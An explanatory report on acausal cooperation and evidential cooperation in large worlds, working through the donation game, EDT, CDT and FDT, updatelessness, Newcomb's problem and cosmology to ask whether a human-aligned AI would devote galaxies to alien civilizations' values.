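# Acausal cooperation and the weight an AI gives to alien values

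## The question and the ideas it rests on

Acausal cooperation is a proposed way for agents to benefit one another without communicating or physically influencing each other at all. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It applies most naturally in a universe so large that most civilizations can never reach each other. Much of the writing on it concerns advanced AI, because an AI far more capable than people might follow the reasoning further and have vast resources to act on it.

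The question is why an AI successfully aligned with human values might spend some of its resources on what alien civilizations want. Such an AI pursues what people want, or perhaps what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer (their "extrapolated volition"). In the scenario considered here, it comes to control many galaxies over a very long time, while other civilizations control galaxies of their own. The AI will never meet most of these civilizations, and they cannot reward it for generosity or retaliate if it ignores them. On the face of it, then, the AI should spend everything it has on human values.

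### Four reasons to weigh alien values

An AI might give weight to alien values because aliens matter morally. If a creature's suffering is equally bad wherever it happens, distance is not a reason to ignore it. There may also be a duty of respect. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) compares humanity to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with companions who have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to go along with them, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

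Human preferences could more directly lead an AI to devote the same resources to alien values. Plenty of people would be glad for alien societies to flourish, much as they are glad that there are whales in seas they will never visit. An AI that helped aliens for this reason would be giving humans what they want, and would not need the aliens to do anything in return.

Two civilizations that expand until they share a border can trade, sign treaties and threaten each other, and norms could develop between them as they have among human societies. An AI that expected such a meeting would have ordinary strategic reasons to prepare for it, apart from any acausal ones.

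An AI can have reason to cooperate acausally with aliens even if it doesn't care about them and shares no border with them. Suppose it cares only about human values, but those values are universe-wide, meaning that they also concern what happens in places the AI can never reach. People who want less suffering, for instance, usually want less of it everywhere. Distant civilizations control resources that could serve this aim. If the AI's willingness to serve their values is correlated with their willingness to serve human values, then the AI can advance human values by devoting galaxies to alien ones.

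That return can come by two routes. In evidential cooperation, the AI's own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose likewise. In acausal trade, each party acts on a prediction of how the other's action depends on its own. The evidential route is better developed. Oesterheld (2017) set it out at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling it "multiverse-wide superrationality" (MSR). Later writers renamed it "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL).

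The rest of this report is about only one of the four reasons, acausal cooperation, which is easy to confuse with the others. If the aliens felt nothing at all, much of the moral concern would lapse, but the case for acausal cooperation would stand, because an unfeeling agent can still run its galaxies in ways that humans would like. That case does depend on the AI's conduct having some bearing on the conduct of others, which the moral concern does not require. Bostrom argues from moral and prudential reasons together, so someone can agree with his conclusion without accepting the acausal part.

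### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The question rests on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose, once, to cooperate or defect. In the version the cognitive scientist Hofstadter uses in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

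A player always earns more by defecting, getting $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. Yet two players who both reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any game has this structure if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone.

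People often escape such traps in daily life because they will meet again or because a court will enforce their contract. A one-shot game has no later round and no court, and civilizations that can never meet are in the same position.

Oesterheld's main illustration is a donation game with more players, adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Everyone cares only about their own bank balance. According to the letter, the organizer chose the players because they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

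| Other players who send C | Payoff for sending C | Payoff for sending D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5 |
| 1 | $2 | $7 |
| 10 | $20 | $25 |
| 19 | $38 | $43 |

D is better by $5 in every row. If all 20 players therefore choose D, each gets $5, while if all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A player does best by defecting alone, which yields $43.

Hofstadter thought that sufficiently rational players would still cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right answer, every rational player facing the same problem will reach the same one. The choice is then between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. He compared the players to schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13. A girl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 should now expect to find 39 on a distant boy's paper, even though her correction has no effect on what he wrote.

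He called this *superrationality*. His definition is recursive, in that superrational players rely on one another's rationality, on one another's reliance on it, and so on. Oesterheld prefers to start from similarity between the players' ways of deciding, because no organizer will vouch for the rationality of a distant civilization. Similarity also comes in degrees. A copy of a player that lacks only one childhood memory will almost certainly send the same letter as the player, but the player's choice is much weaker evidence of what someone who reasons quite differently will do.

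In 1983 Hofstadter tried a 20-player dilemma on his friends, with different payoffs from Oesterheld's. To his dismay, fourteen defected and six cooperated, and he thought some of the six had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The result is poor evidence that people are superrational. It has little bearing on whether they ought to be, and even less on what two very similar AIs would do.

### What the decision theories make of the game

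Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. One player's letter has no effect on the other 19, so a CDT player treats the chance that each of them cooperates as fixed, at some value *p*. Sending C then has an expected payoff of 38*p* dollars, and sending D has one of 38*p* + 5, so D is better whatever *p* is. This holds even against a psychological twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it.

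Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. An EDT player therefore works with two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that another player sends C given that I do, and *b* the chance that the other player sends C given that I send D. The expected payoffs are 38*a* for C and 38*b* + 5 for D, so the player cooperates when

38*a* > 38*b* + 5, or *a* − *b* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

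C is worth more to me than D only if my choosing C raises each other player's chance of choosing C by more than about 13 percentage points. If the chance rises from 40% to 60%, C is worth $22.80 and D $20.20. If it rises only from 45% to 55%, C is worth $20.90 and D $22.10, so an EDT player defects.

In this setting, *correlation* means the gap between *a* and *b*, which is the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about another's. It describes what a player should believe before seeing the replies, and a player can form that belief without a record of past games.

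The threshold falls as the number of players grows. With a million other players it would be 5 in 2,000,000, or one in 400,000, so a weak correlation with very many agents could matter as much as a strong one with a few. But this calculation assumes that each C pays $2 to every other player, however many there are. A stock of galaxies can't keep giving each civilization the same benefit as their number grows, unless a single use of the galaxies can please many civilizations at once.

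*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory, FDT, under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. The paper compares two agents with the same procedure to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. Suppose that *m* of the other 19 players decide by the same procedure as I do, and that the rest decide independently. If the procedure outputs C, I receive 2*m* dollars from those *m* players and give up the $5 for defecting. An FDT player therefore cooperates if *m* is at least 3.

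FDT and EDT often agree, but they treat some correlations differently. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard account, an EDT agent abstains because deciding to smoke would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right. Most non-causal theories support superrational cooperation, so the case for it does not depend on choosing one of them. Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that even some variants of CDT lead to cooperation between agents with identical source code.

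Decision theories also differ in whether they have *updatelessness*. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. To show why this matters, Oesterheld adds a postal worker who predicts almost perfectly to the donation game. As a player hands in a C, the postal worker reveals that 18 of the other players will defect and one will cooperate. Sending C is now worth $2 to the player, and sending D is worth $7. The player's choice no longer gives evidence about what the others will do, so the evidential reason to cooperate is gone.

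But every other player hears a similar prediction and defects in response, which is a large part of why the predictions come true. An updateless player asks which policy would have been best before anyone spoke to the postal worker. If all 20 players send C whatever they hear, each collects $38, so the updateless player sends C. Oesterheld summarizes the general point as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

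The effect can arise without other players. In the thought experiment *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. The issue is practical for an AI because it might learn a lot about other civilizations before it considers cooperating with them.

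### The size of the universe and causal contact

Acausal cooperation with aliens matters only if there are aliens whose decisions correlate with ours. We can observe only part of the universe, because light from farther away has not had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Observers near the limit of our view would see a region centred on themselves, much of it invisible to us. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* says it would be "an uncanny coincidence" if everything that exists lay inside our view.

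Two places are *out of causal contact* when nothing that happens in either can influence the other. No influence travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies keeps expanding, so a signal sent now between most pairs of places would never arrive. A ship that set out today might never reach some of the galaxies we can see, because the light we see left them long ago. Even an AI that spread at nearly the speed of light could reach only a small part of the universe. The separate "universes" in Treutlein's model can be far-apart regions of ordinary space, so evidential cooperation doesn't require parallel universes.

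How much lies beyond the edge is less certain. According to Bostrom, space would be infinite if it were flat or negatively curved, much the same on average everywhere, and free of large-scale loops that would bring a traveller back to the start. Measurements show that the observable region is very close to flat, but they cannot rule out a positive curvature too slight to detect, which would make the universe finite, though still enormous. Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called the spatially infinite model the simplest and most popular cosmological model.

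Some physical theories would add further civilizations. Under eternal inflation, our universe is one of many, and the physical constants differ among them. Under the many-worlds interpretation, every quantum event splits the world into branches. Support for many-worlds among physicists ranged from 10% to 50% in the informal polls that Oesterheld collected. Bostrom is cautious about relying on many-worlds because the branches that contain other civilizations might have so little weight that they should count for less. Since the argument needs only one of these routes to a *large universe*, doubts about many-worlds weaken it only a little.

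A large universe does not necessarily contain other civilizations. If it is infinite and much the same everywhere, anything that happened here with more than zero probability also happens elsewhere, infinitely often. If it is finite, the number of civilizations depends on how often life and intelligence arise, which nobody knows. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that the observable universe contains even one other civilization. An infinite universe also raises a problem. If it already contains infinite good and bad, it is hard to see how any act could make the total better. This problem is just as serious for any ethics that adds up value across the whole universe.

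An agent that is unsure whether the universe is large can still have reason to act as though it is. Oesterheld argues that a choice correlated with many others does more good in a crowded universe than in an empty one, so even at 50% credence the crowded case should dominate the decision. This argument works for an agent that values total welfare, but one that values average welfare would have more influence in a small universe and might do better to plan for that case.

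## The argument from evidential cooperation

Oesterheld's 2017 argument treats civilizations that can never meet as players in the donation game. Each has resources that it could spend on its own values or on someone else's. None can see or affect what the others do, but some of them think alike. The argument needs five premises:

1. Very many agents elsewhere in the universe face choices similar to ours.
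2. A correlation between two choices can be a reason to act, even if neither choice affects the other.
3. Our choices correlate with those of some agents whose values differ from ours.
4. We and they have universe-wide values, and each side can sometimes help the other at little cost to itself.
5. Each side can find out enough about what the other wants to be of use.

If all five hold, we should give those agents' values some weight when deciding how to use our own resources, because doing so is evidence that they give weight to ours. "We" can mean people or an AI acting on human values.

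Premise 2 is where causal and evidential decision theorists disagree. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* challenges premises 3 and 5, arguing that the agents whose choices correlate with a given person's either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. Premises 1 and 4 depend less on decision theory, since they concern what the universe contains and what its agents want.

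### The suffering reducer and the art lover

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can keep reducing it, which gains 1 unit for her own values. Or she can use the same resources to create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which gains nothing for her values but 100 units for agents elsewhere who care about things other than suffering. If she considers only the effects of her action, the first option is better for her.

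An agent somewhere else cares mainly about art and about how interesting the world is. Her world is already so interesting that further effort would add little. It also contains much misery, including war and loneliness (common themes in art), the suffering of wild animals, and blood sports. She could relieve much of this with little effort, and she knows that agents elsewhere would want her to.

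Suppose the art lover's options mirror the suffering reducer's. Each gets 1 unit if both serve only their own values, and 100 if each serves the other's. By helping, the suffering reducer gives up 1 unit and may gain 100. By the same evidential reasoning as in the donation game, she should help if doing so raises the art lover's chance of helping by more than one percentage point.

The required correlation depends on how large the benefit of receiving help is relative to the loss from giving it. If the art lover could provide only 2 units instead of 100, the suffering reducer would need a rise of more than 50 percentage points in the probability that the art lover helps. Oesterheld's general rule for two such players is that the benefit must exceed the loss divided by the rise in probability. When each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the probability rises from 20% to 80%,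 or by 0.6, so the benefit must be more than five-thirds of the loss.

To decide, the suffering reducer only has to compare what she gives up with what she might receive, both measured by her own values. She doesn't have to compare her units of value with another agent's, which is notoriously difficult.

### A billion weak correlations

Few distant agents will resemble us closely, but large numbers can make up for weak correlations, as in the donation game. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all on this question, many because they have never heard of the idea. If that leaves a billion agents out of ten trillion, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Some of the other 99.99% may benefit from our help and do nothing in return, but these free riders don't change that figure.

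Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number may bring to mind *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough for paying to have the higher expected value. Oesterheld replies that the victim of the mugging will almost certainly get nothing, whereas the cooperator will very probably get something. He compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue ones. Likewise, if a billion agents decide independently, chance will typically change the number of cooperators by no more than about 16,000, which is tiny compared with a shift of 10 million.

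As Oesterheld acknowledges, this reply relies on the agents' decisions being mostly independent. A mistake that all the agents make doesn't average out, however many agents there are. A reader's comment on Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* (2024) lists reasons why outcomes may be correlated. For instance, correlated agents will tend to share biases, and aligning an AI may be similarly hard everywhere.

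So it matters what the 1% means. If each agent separately has a 1% chance of being swayed, then about 10 million will be. If instead there is a 1% chance that the whole line of reasoning is right and all billion agents follow us, and a 99% chance that none do, the expected number is still 10 million, but we will probably gain nothing. Plenty of people insure against 1% risks, so acting on those odds is hardly a case of Pascal's mugging. But the example of the box of balls shouldn't reassure someone who thinks the reasoning has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

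Having more agents also multiplies the losses from compromise. The suffering reducer's choice is evidence about other suffering reducers as well as about art lovers, and each suffering reducer who helps someone else gives up a unit of suffering reduction. Treutlein's model includes these losses. With very many agents, what one agent does in her own region hardly affects the total, so she has to weigh what her values gain when agents with other values compromise against what they lose when agents who share her values compromise.

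Suppose that a fraction *q* of all agents are suffering reducers, that the rest are art lovers, and that everyone follows the same policy. If nobody helps anyone, suffering reduction gets an average of *q* units per agent. If everyone helps, it gets 100(1 − *q*). Cooperation is better for the suffering reducers if *q* is below 100/101, or about 99%. If help were worth only 2 units, *q* would have to be below two-thirds.

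The number of agents no longer appears in this calculation. A billion weak correlations can make what the agent gives up locally by cooperating negligible, but they can't make a trade worthwhile if too few agents with other values respond. If the suffering reducer's choice were much stronger evidence about other suffering reducers than about art lovers, that would count against cooperating, just as a higher *q* would.

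### Helping agents who cannot help back

Ordinary cooperation usually needs some way to return a favour, but Oesterheld argues that evidential cooperation does not. He shows why with six players in a circle, each of whom can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. They play only once, and nobody can repay the player who pays her. But if the players think alike, one player's giving is evidence that the player before her gives too. She should give if doing so raises that chance by more than 40 percentage points, since 40% of $5 is $2.

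If the players went around the circle many times, ordinary reciprocity might also lead them to keep giving. Each player could copy what the previous player last did, so that my generosity eventually came back to me. But a single player who didn't pass it on would break the chain, and a longer chain is more likely to break. The evidential reason to give depends only on a correlation between me and the player before me, so the length of the circle doesn't affect it.

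Oesterheld then replaces the circle with a ladder. Each player can help only those further down, so no one can return a favour. The players don't know their own positions. A player on a long ladder is probably not at the top, so there is probably someone above her in much the same situation, and she has the same reason to give as in the circle.

Distant civilizations could stand in this relation to each other. Oesterheld describes a man called Luca who believes that some universes consist entirely of computation, and that computation alone can't produce consciousness. Luca cares only about conscious experience, so nothing the inhabitants of those universes do there could matter to him. But they may have wishes about his universe, and some of these may be easy to grant. Oesterheld thinks Luca should grant those, because other agents whom Luca can't help may face the same question about him.

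The same reasoning applies to agents who don't know we exist. A civilization whose surroundings give no hint of life elsewhere may never think of helping us. If we help it anyway, that is some evidence that civilizations we have never thought of are helping us.

Cooperation on the ladder can collapse if the players learn their positions. Number 1 knows that nobody can help her, so she keeps her $2. Number 2 foresees this and keeps his, and so on down the ladder. Players who are updateless, or who committed themselves before learning their positions, would still give. This could matter a great deal to a powerful AI. In another of Oesterheld's examples, civilizations conceal themselves, so none knows which is the strongest. If they all advertised their power instead, the strongest would learn its position and, unless it was updateless or already committed, would lose its evidential reason to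 be friendly.

### Which agents to leave out

Oesterheld thinks we can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows that this rule doesn't exclude her, and if others adopt the same rule, it won't exclude us. Helping only those who can repay us is riskier, because it is evidence that others do the same, including some whom we could never repay. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong similarly argues that two evidential reasoners can cooperate without interacting if they expect to reach the same decision, but that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist.

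The line therefore depends on how agents decide, which has little to do with whether they matter morally. As Oesterheld points out, it excludes young children and most or all non-human animals, as well as the many philosophers who accept causal decision theory. He cares about all of them anyway, for moral reasons. An AI that cooperated acausally but lacked that concern would have no reason to protect distant animals for their own sake, though it would have a reason to protect them if some cooperating civilization wanted it to.

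Some agents reason in the right way, but we still can't do anything for them. Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, an intelligent species that is very interested in acausal cooperation but cares only about Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs, so nothing we do here could please them. Milder favouritism would be less of an obstacle, because agents who cared only about conscious beings, or only about those with language, could still want things to go well for humans.

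Values that concern only the agent's own conduct are a problem too. If all I want is never to tell a lie myself, honesty in another galaxy does nothing for me. But most people who refuse to kill also want others to commit fewer murders, and a distant civilization could serve that wish. In a 2014 survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2% said they would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. This suggests that consequences matter to many philosophers who don't identify as consequentialists.

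### Whether there are enough such agents

Premise 1 requires a large universe and agents in it who think about acausal cooperation roughly as we do, and whose civilizations last long enough to have resources to spare. As with civilizations in general, the rarity of such agents would be a problem mainly if the universe is finite. Oesterheld adds that even a small universe could contain many civilizations out of contact with each other if it went through endless cycles of expansion and collapse.

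The universe could also be too large for the argument. According to *modal realism*, every possible world is as real as ours, so everything that can happen does happen somewhere, whatever we do, and it is hard to say why any choice is better than another. Premise 1 is most useful if the universe is big enough to hold many correlated agents but our choice is still evidence about how common different outcomes are. I think the premise is plausible given present cosmology, but the evidence for it comes mostly from theories about the size of the universe and hardly at all from knowledge of how often civilizations arise.

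### Universe-wide values and cheap help

*Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) sets a demanding standard for universe-wide values. Someone meets it only if a large enough impact on places they can never reach would dominate their judgment of which choice was best, so caring a little about those places isn't enough.

Human values seem to meet this standard only in part. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give only small amounts to charity, and usually prefer local causes. He infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near. Finnveden suggests that the argument applies to the universe-wide part of such a person's values, which can then bargain with the rest. He has not worked out whether mixing values this way creates further problems.

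An AI aligned with human values would inherit this mixture. People's wish for less suffering everywhere would give it a reason to seek help from distant civilizations, but their wish for their own families to be comfortable would not. Reflection might strengthen either kind of wish, so premise 4 could be more or less true of people's extrapolated volition than of people today.

Another part of the premise is that helping can require little sacrifice. Treutlein illustrates this with an example adapted from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish, so spending *x* units on his values in one place is worth √(2*x*) to him.

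If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. Suppose instead that each spends 2 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Bob now gets √4 = 2 from each of them, for a total of 4, and Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11. Both are better off with the same resources, because the first units spent on Bob's values in Alice's region do more for him than the last units he was spending in his own.

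Not every pair of agents can gain like this. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each ruling a universe with 100 tons of steel. Every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton less for paperclips, so a swap gains them nothing. If production also becomes more efficient with scale, both do best by making only their own product.

Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous. He concedes that agents often know their own values best and may therefore be best at serving them. He answers that agents with different goals mostly pursue the same intermediate goals, such as money and political influence, which can later serve any values.

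That answer applies better to people today than to the AI in question. An AI that already controls its galaxies has finished acquiring general-purpose resources and must decide what to make with them. Its skill at serving its own makers could then be a reason to specialize. The argument that it can help other civilizations while giving up little would then depend on diminishing returns, differences between regions, and projects that please several civilizations at once.

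Diminishing returns can also work against cooperation if they apply across the whole universe. Some agents might want a particular theorem to be proved somewhere and not care how many times. In a large universe another civilization has probably proved it already, so our proof would add nothing. Other agents might care about average happiness, so the value to them of what we do here would depend on how things are everywhere else. Treutlein excludes such values in many of his results by assuming *additive separability*, which means that an agent's total utility is the sum of what each region contributes. This makes cooperation much simpler, because everyone can help locally without knowing what the others are doing.

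### Infinite totals

An infinite universe makes premise 1 easy to satisfy, but it makes total gains hard to compare. Suppose every region of a certain size contains one suffering reducer and one art lover. If they all serve only their own values, suffering reduction gains 1 unit per region, and if they all serve each other's, it gains 100. Over infinitely many regions, both totals are infinite, so ordinary arithmetic doesn't rank cooperation above defection. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and admits that this assumption is a problem, since an infinite universe is the most likely setting for evidential cooperation.

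One way to repair the calculation is to compare the average gain per region within a sphere that grows without limit. The average is 100 with cooperation and 1 without, however large the sphere becomes, so cooperation is better even though both totals are infinite.

By this measure, a single local act is worth nothing, because its finite effect shrinks to zero when averaged over infinitely many regions. A correlated choice can still count, since it is evidence about what happens in a fixed share of all regions. Oesterheld borrows Bostrom's term "class action" for such choices, and is unsure whether they make infinite ethics harder or are a step towards solving it. If averages are the right measure, an evidential reasoner in an infinite universe has reasons to act that a causal reasoner lacks.

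But averages also have problems. Rearranging the same infinite collection of regions can change the average, even though nobody in any region is better or worse off. And if other universes share no space with ours, it is unclear where to draw the sphere. Oesterheld and Treutlein both expect a good theory of infinite ethics to preserve most of the finite conclusions, though neither proves it.

Treutlein worries more that an infinite universe may contain a continuum of agents whose values shade into one another. Sorting them into a finite number of types might give roughly the same results as his model. But he also thinks the general case could raise quite different problems.

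## Whether correlation without causation is a reason to act

A causal decision theorist can accept that the universe is enormous, that the AI's choice is good evidence about what distant civilizations choose, and that their help would be worth far more to human values than what the AI gives up to help them. She denies only that this evidence gives the AI a reason to help.

### The case for keeping the galaxies

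Some number of distant civilizations will serve human values, and nothing the AI does can change that number. Suppose the AI is deciding what to do with one galaxy. If it uses the galaxy for alien values, human values get only the help those civilizations provide. If it uses the galaxy for human values, they get the same help plus the galaxy. The second choice is better by one galaxy however many civilizations help, even if none do, so the AI doesn't have to estimate the number.

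Imagine a friend of humanity who can see the whole universe and knows who is helping. Whatever she sees, she will hope that the AI keeps the galaxy. The AI can't hear from her, but it knows what she would advise, and it seems irrational to ignore someone who shares your aims and knows more than you do. An evidentialist will reply that the AI lacks her knowledge, and that if it had it, its choice would no longer be evidence about anyone, as in the case of the postal worker. A causalist will find this defence strange, because it makes the reason for helping depend on ignorance.

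Dominance arguments are not always sound. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather not have studied. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying affects it. Both sides agree that a dominance argument works only if the facts it holds fixed are independent of the choice, but they disagree about what kind of independence it needs. A causalist requires only that the AI's choice not affect how many civilizations help. An evidentialist also requires that the choice not be evidence of how many help, and this condition may not hold in a large universe.

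In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, EDT and CDT both multiply the value of each possible world by a probability and add up the results. They differ only in which probability they use. EDT uses P(W | A), the probability of world W given that the agent does A. CDT uses P(A □→ W), the probability that W would come about if the agent were to do A. The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

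### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

The standard test case is *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being with a perfect record of predicting people has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. A causalist takes both because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, while an evidentialist takes only the opaque box because people who do so nearly always find the million.

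Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious but that people split about evenly over what it was, according to *Newcomb's Problem*. Philosophers still disagree. Of the 1,071 who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. About 31% gave other answers, such as being undecided. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That is a small sample, and a majority of experts can be wrong, but it would be rash to build an AI on the assumption that CDT is discredited.

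The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that Newcomb's problem is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two prisoners gets $1,000 for informing on the other, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. The other prisoner's silence corresponds to the full box. Let *c* be the probability that the two make the same choice. An evidentialist values staying silent at 1,000,000*c* dollars and informing at 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *c*), so she stays silent if *c* is above 0.5005. Because the stakes are so unequal, evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices even when the prisoners' choices match only slightly more than half the time.

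CDT looks weakest when the other players are exact copies of you. Oesterheld imagines playing the donation game with 19 atom-by-atom duplicates of yourself, all in identical surroundings. If they decide deterministically, they must all make the same choice. The dominance argument relies on comparing sending C with sending D while the duplicates send C, which cannot happen. Everyone gets $38 if they all send C and $5 if they all send D, and a player who reasons causally can predict that she will get $5.

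Evidentialists turn this into a general challenge, known as "Why ain'cha rich?" If causal reasoning is rational, it is odd that its users so reliably end up poorer. Lewis replied that they never had the chance to be rich. By the time a two-boxer chooses, her opaque box is already empty, so the best she can do is take the thousand. On this view, the being rewards irrationality, and a rational person can only regret that she isn't the type it rewards.

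The challenge also causes trouble for EDT. If both boxes are transparent, you can already see whether the million is there, so taking one box gives you no new evidence about it. Evidentialists then take both, and a being that predicts this leaves them as poor as the causalists. To get rich in every such case, an agent must also be updateless.

But the causalist can lose even when there is no predictor to blame. The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such that it would cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false, and you can't change the past, so a causalist takes Bet 1. In a deterministic world this guarantees that P is false, so she loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some causalists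 doubt that this is a genuine choice, since P already settles what the agent will do.

No experiment could decide between the theories, because they disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Oesterheld notes that if he cooperated with a copy of himself and won, a causalist would answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that he would have won more by defecting.

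### Symptoms and reasons

The best-known objection to EDT is that it treats symptoms as reasons to act. Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking lesion example is one of several *medical Newcomb problems*. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's version, in which a gene makes people prone to throat abscesses and fond of chewing gum. Gum slightly protects the throat. The figures below are the shares of people who die of an abscess.

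| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk for people with and without the gene. But suppose that nine in ten chewers have the gene and only one in ten non-chewers do. About 81% of chewers then die of an abscess, compared with 20% of non-chewers. Someone who relied only on these two figures would give up gum to avoid the bad news, and would be slightly more likely to die as a result. If EDT leads to this choice, a critic can say that an AI helping aliens makes the same mistake, by doing something useless because it would be a good sign.

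The usual answer is the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in 1982. A gene can affect a choice only through something the chooser can notice, such as a craving, or "tickle". Once she has noticed the craving, she already has the evidence about her genes, and whether she gives in to it adds nothing more. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) says of the smoking case that the gene "screens off" the act from the disease, meaning that, given the gene, the probability of cancer is the same whether or not the person smokes. Knowing about the craving screens off the act in the same way.

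Oesterheld adds that the people in the study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses. They chewed it because they liked it. Someone who has read the study and decides by applying EDT to it is choosing for a different reason, so she may learn little from the statistics about what her own choice is evidence of. He compares this with seeing a wet lawn when you know that a sprinkler has been on. The sprinkler already explains the water, so the wet grass isn't evidence of rain.

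The defence works well when the agent knows her own motives. It is weaker if the gene influences her in a way she can't detect, for instance by making certain arguments seem more persuasive. Then even a careful decision to chew would be some evidence that she has the gene, and abstaining could still be the rational choice under EDT. An AI with an accurate record of its own reasoning might be less vulnerable to this problem than a person.

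Evidentialists also risk screening off too much. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent in Newcomb's problem should evaluate each act on the assumption that she has already decided on an option. Going through with the decision is then no further evidence about the prediction, so she takes both boxes. The same assumption would remove the AI's reason to help aliens. An evidentialist who wants to keep that reason has to account for cravings and other influences on a decision without assuming its result. This is defensible because an agent can know her motives before she has worked out what to do, but she can't deliberate about a choice while taking the answer as given.

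Oesterheld also argues that the two kinds of correlation have different sources. Chewing gum correlates with abscesses because a gene causes both. Two agents who reason alike can both cooperate without a common cause, just as two people who correctly add the same numbers get the same answer. Several proposed theories, including a variant of CDT from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, give weight only to the second kind of correlation, so an agent who followed one of them would chew the gum and still cooperate.

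Vassend's own objection to EDT rests on cases, without predictors or copies, in which the best act has no influence on the outcome. Suppose a doctor has several drugs, all of which would make her patient worse. She should do nothing, and the natural reason is that doing nothing doesn't affect the patient's chances. EDT can't justify inaction this way. If an act is irrelevant as evidence about recovery, then the chance of recovery given that act equals the overall chance, which is a weighted average across everything the doctor might do. An average can't be higher than all the other figures in it, so some other act must be at least as good. EDT can still recommend doing nothing, but only by treating inaction as evidence that recovery is more likely.

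An evidentialist might answer that EDT requires her only to decide by conditional probabilities and leaves open how she arrives at them. Vassend disagrees, arguing that the theories no longer differ if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, and that a full theory of rational action should in any case capture the reasons for a choice as well as the verdict. This is a serious argument against EDT as a complete account of rational choice. It is weaker against acausal cooperation, because someone can agree that the doctor needs causal reasoning and still refuse to treat an exact copy's choice as fixed.

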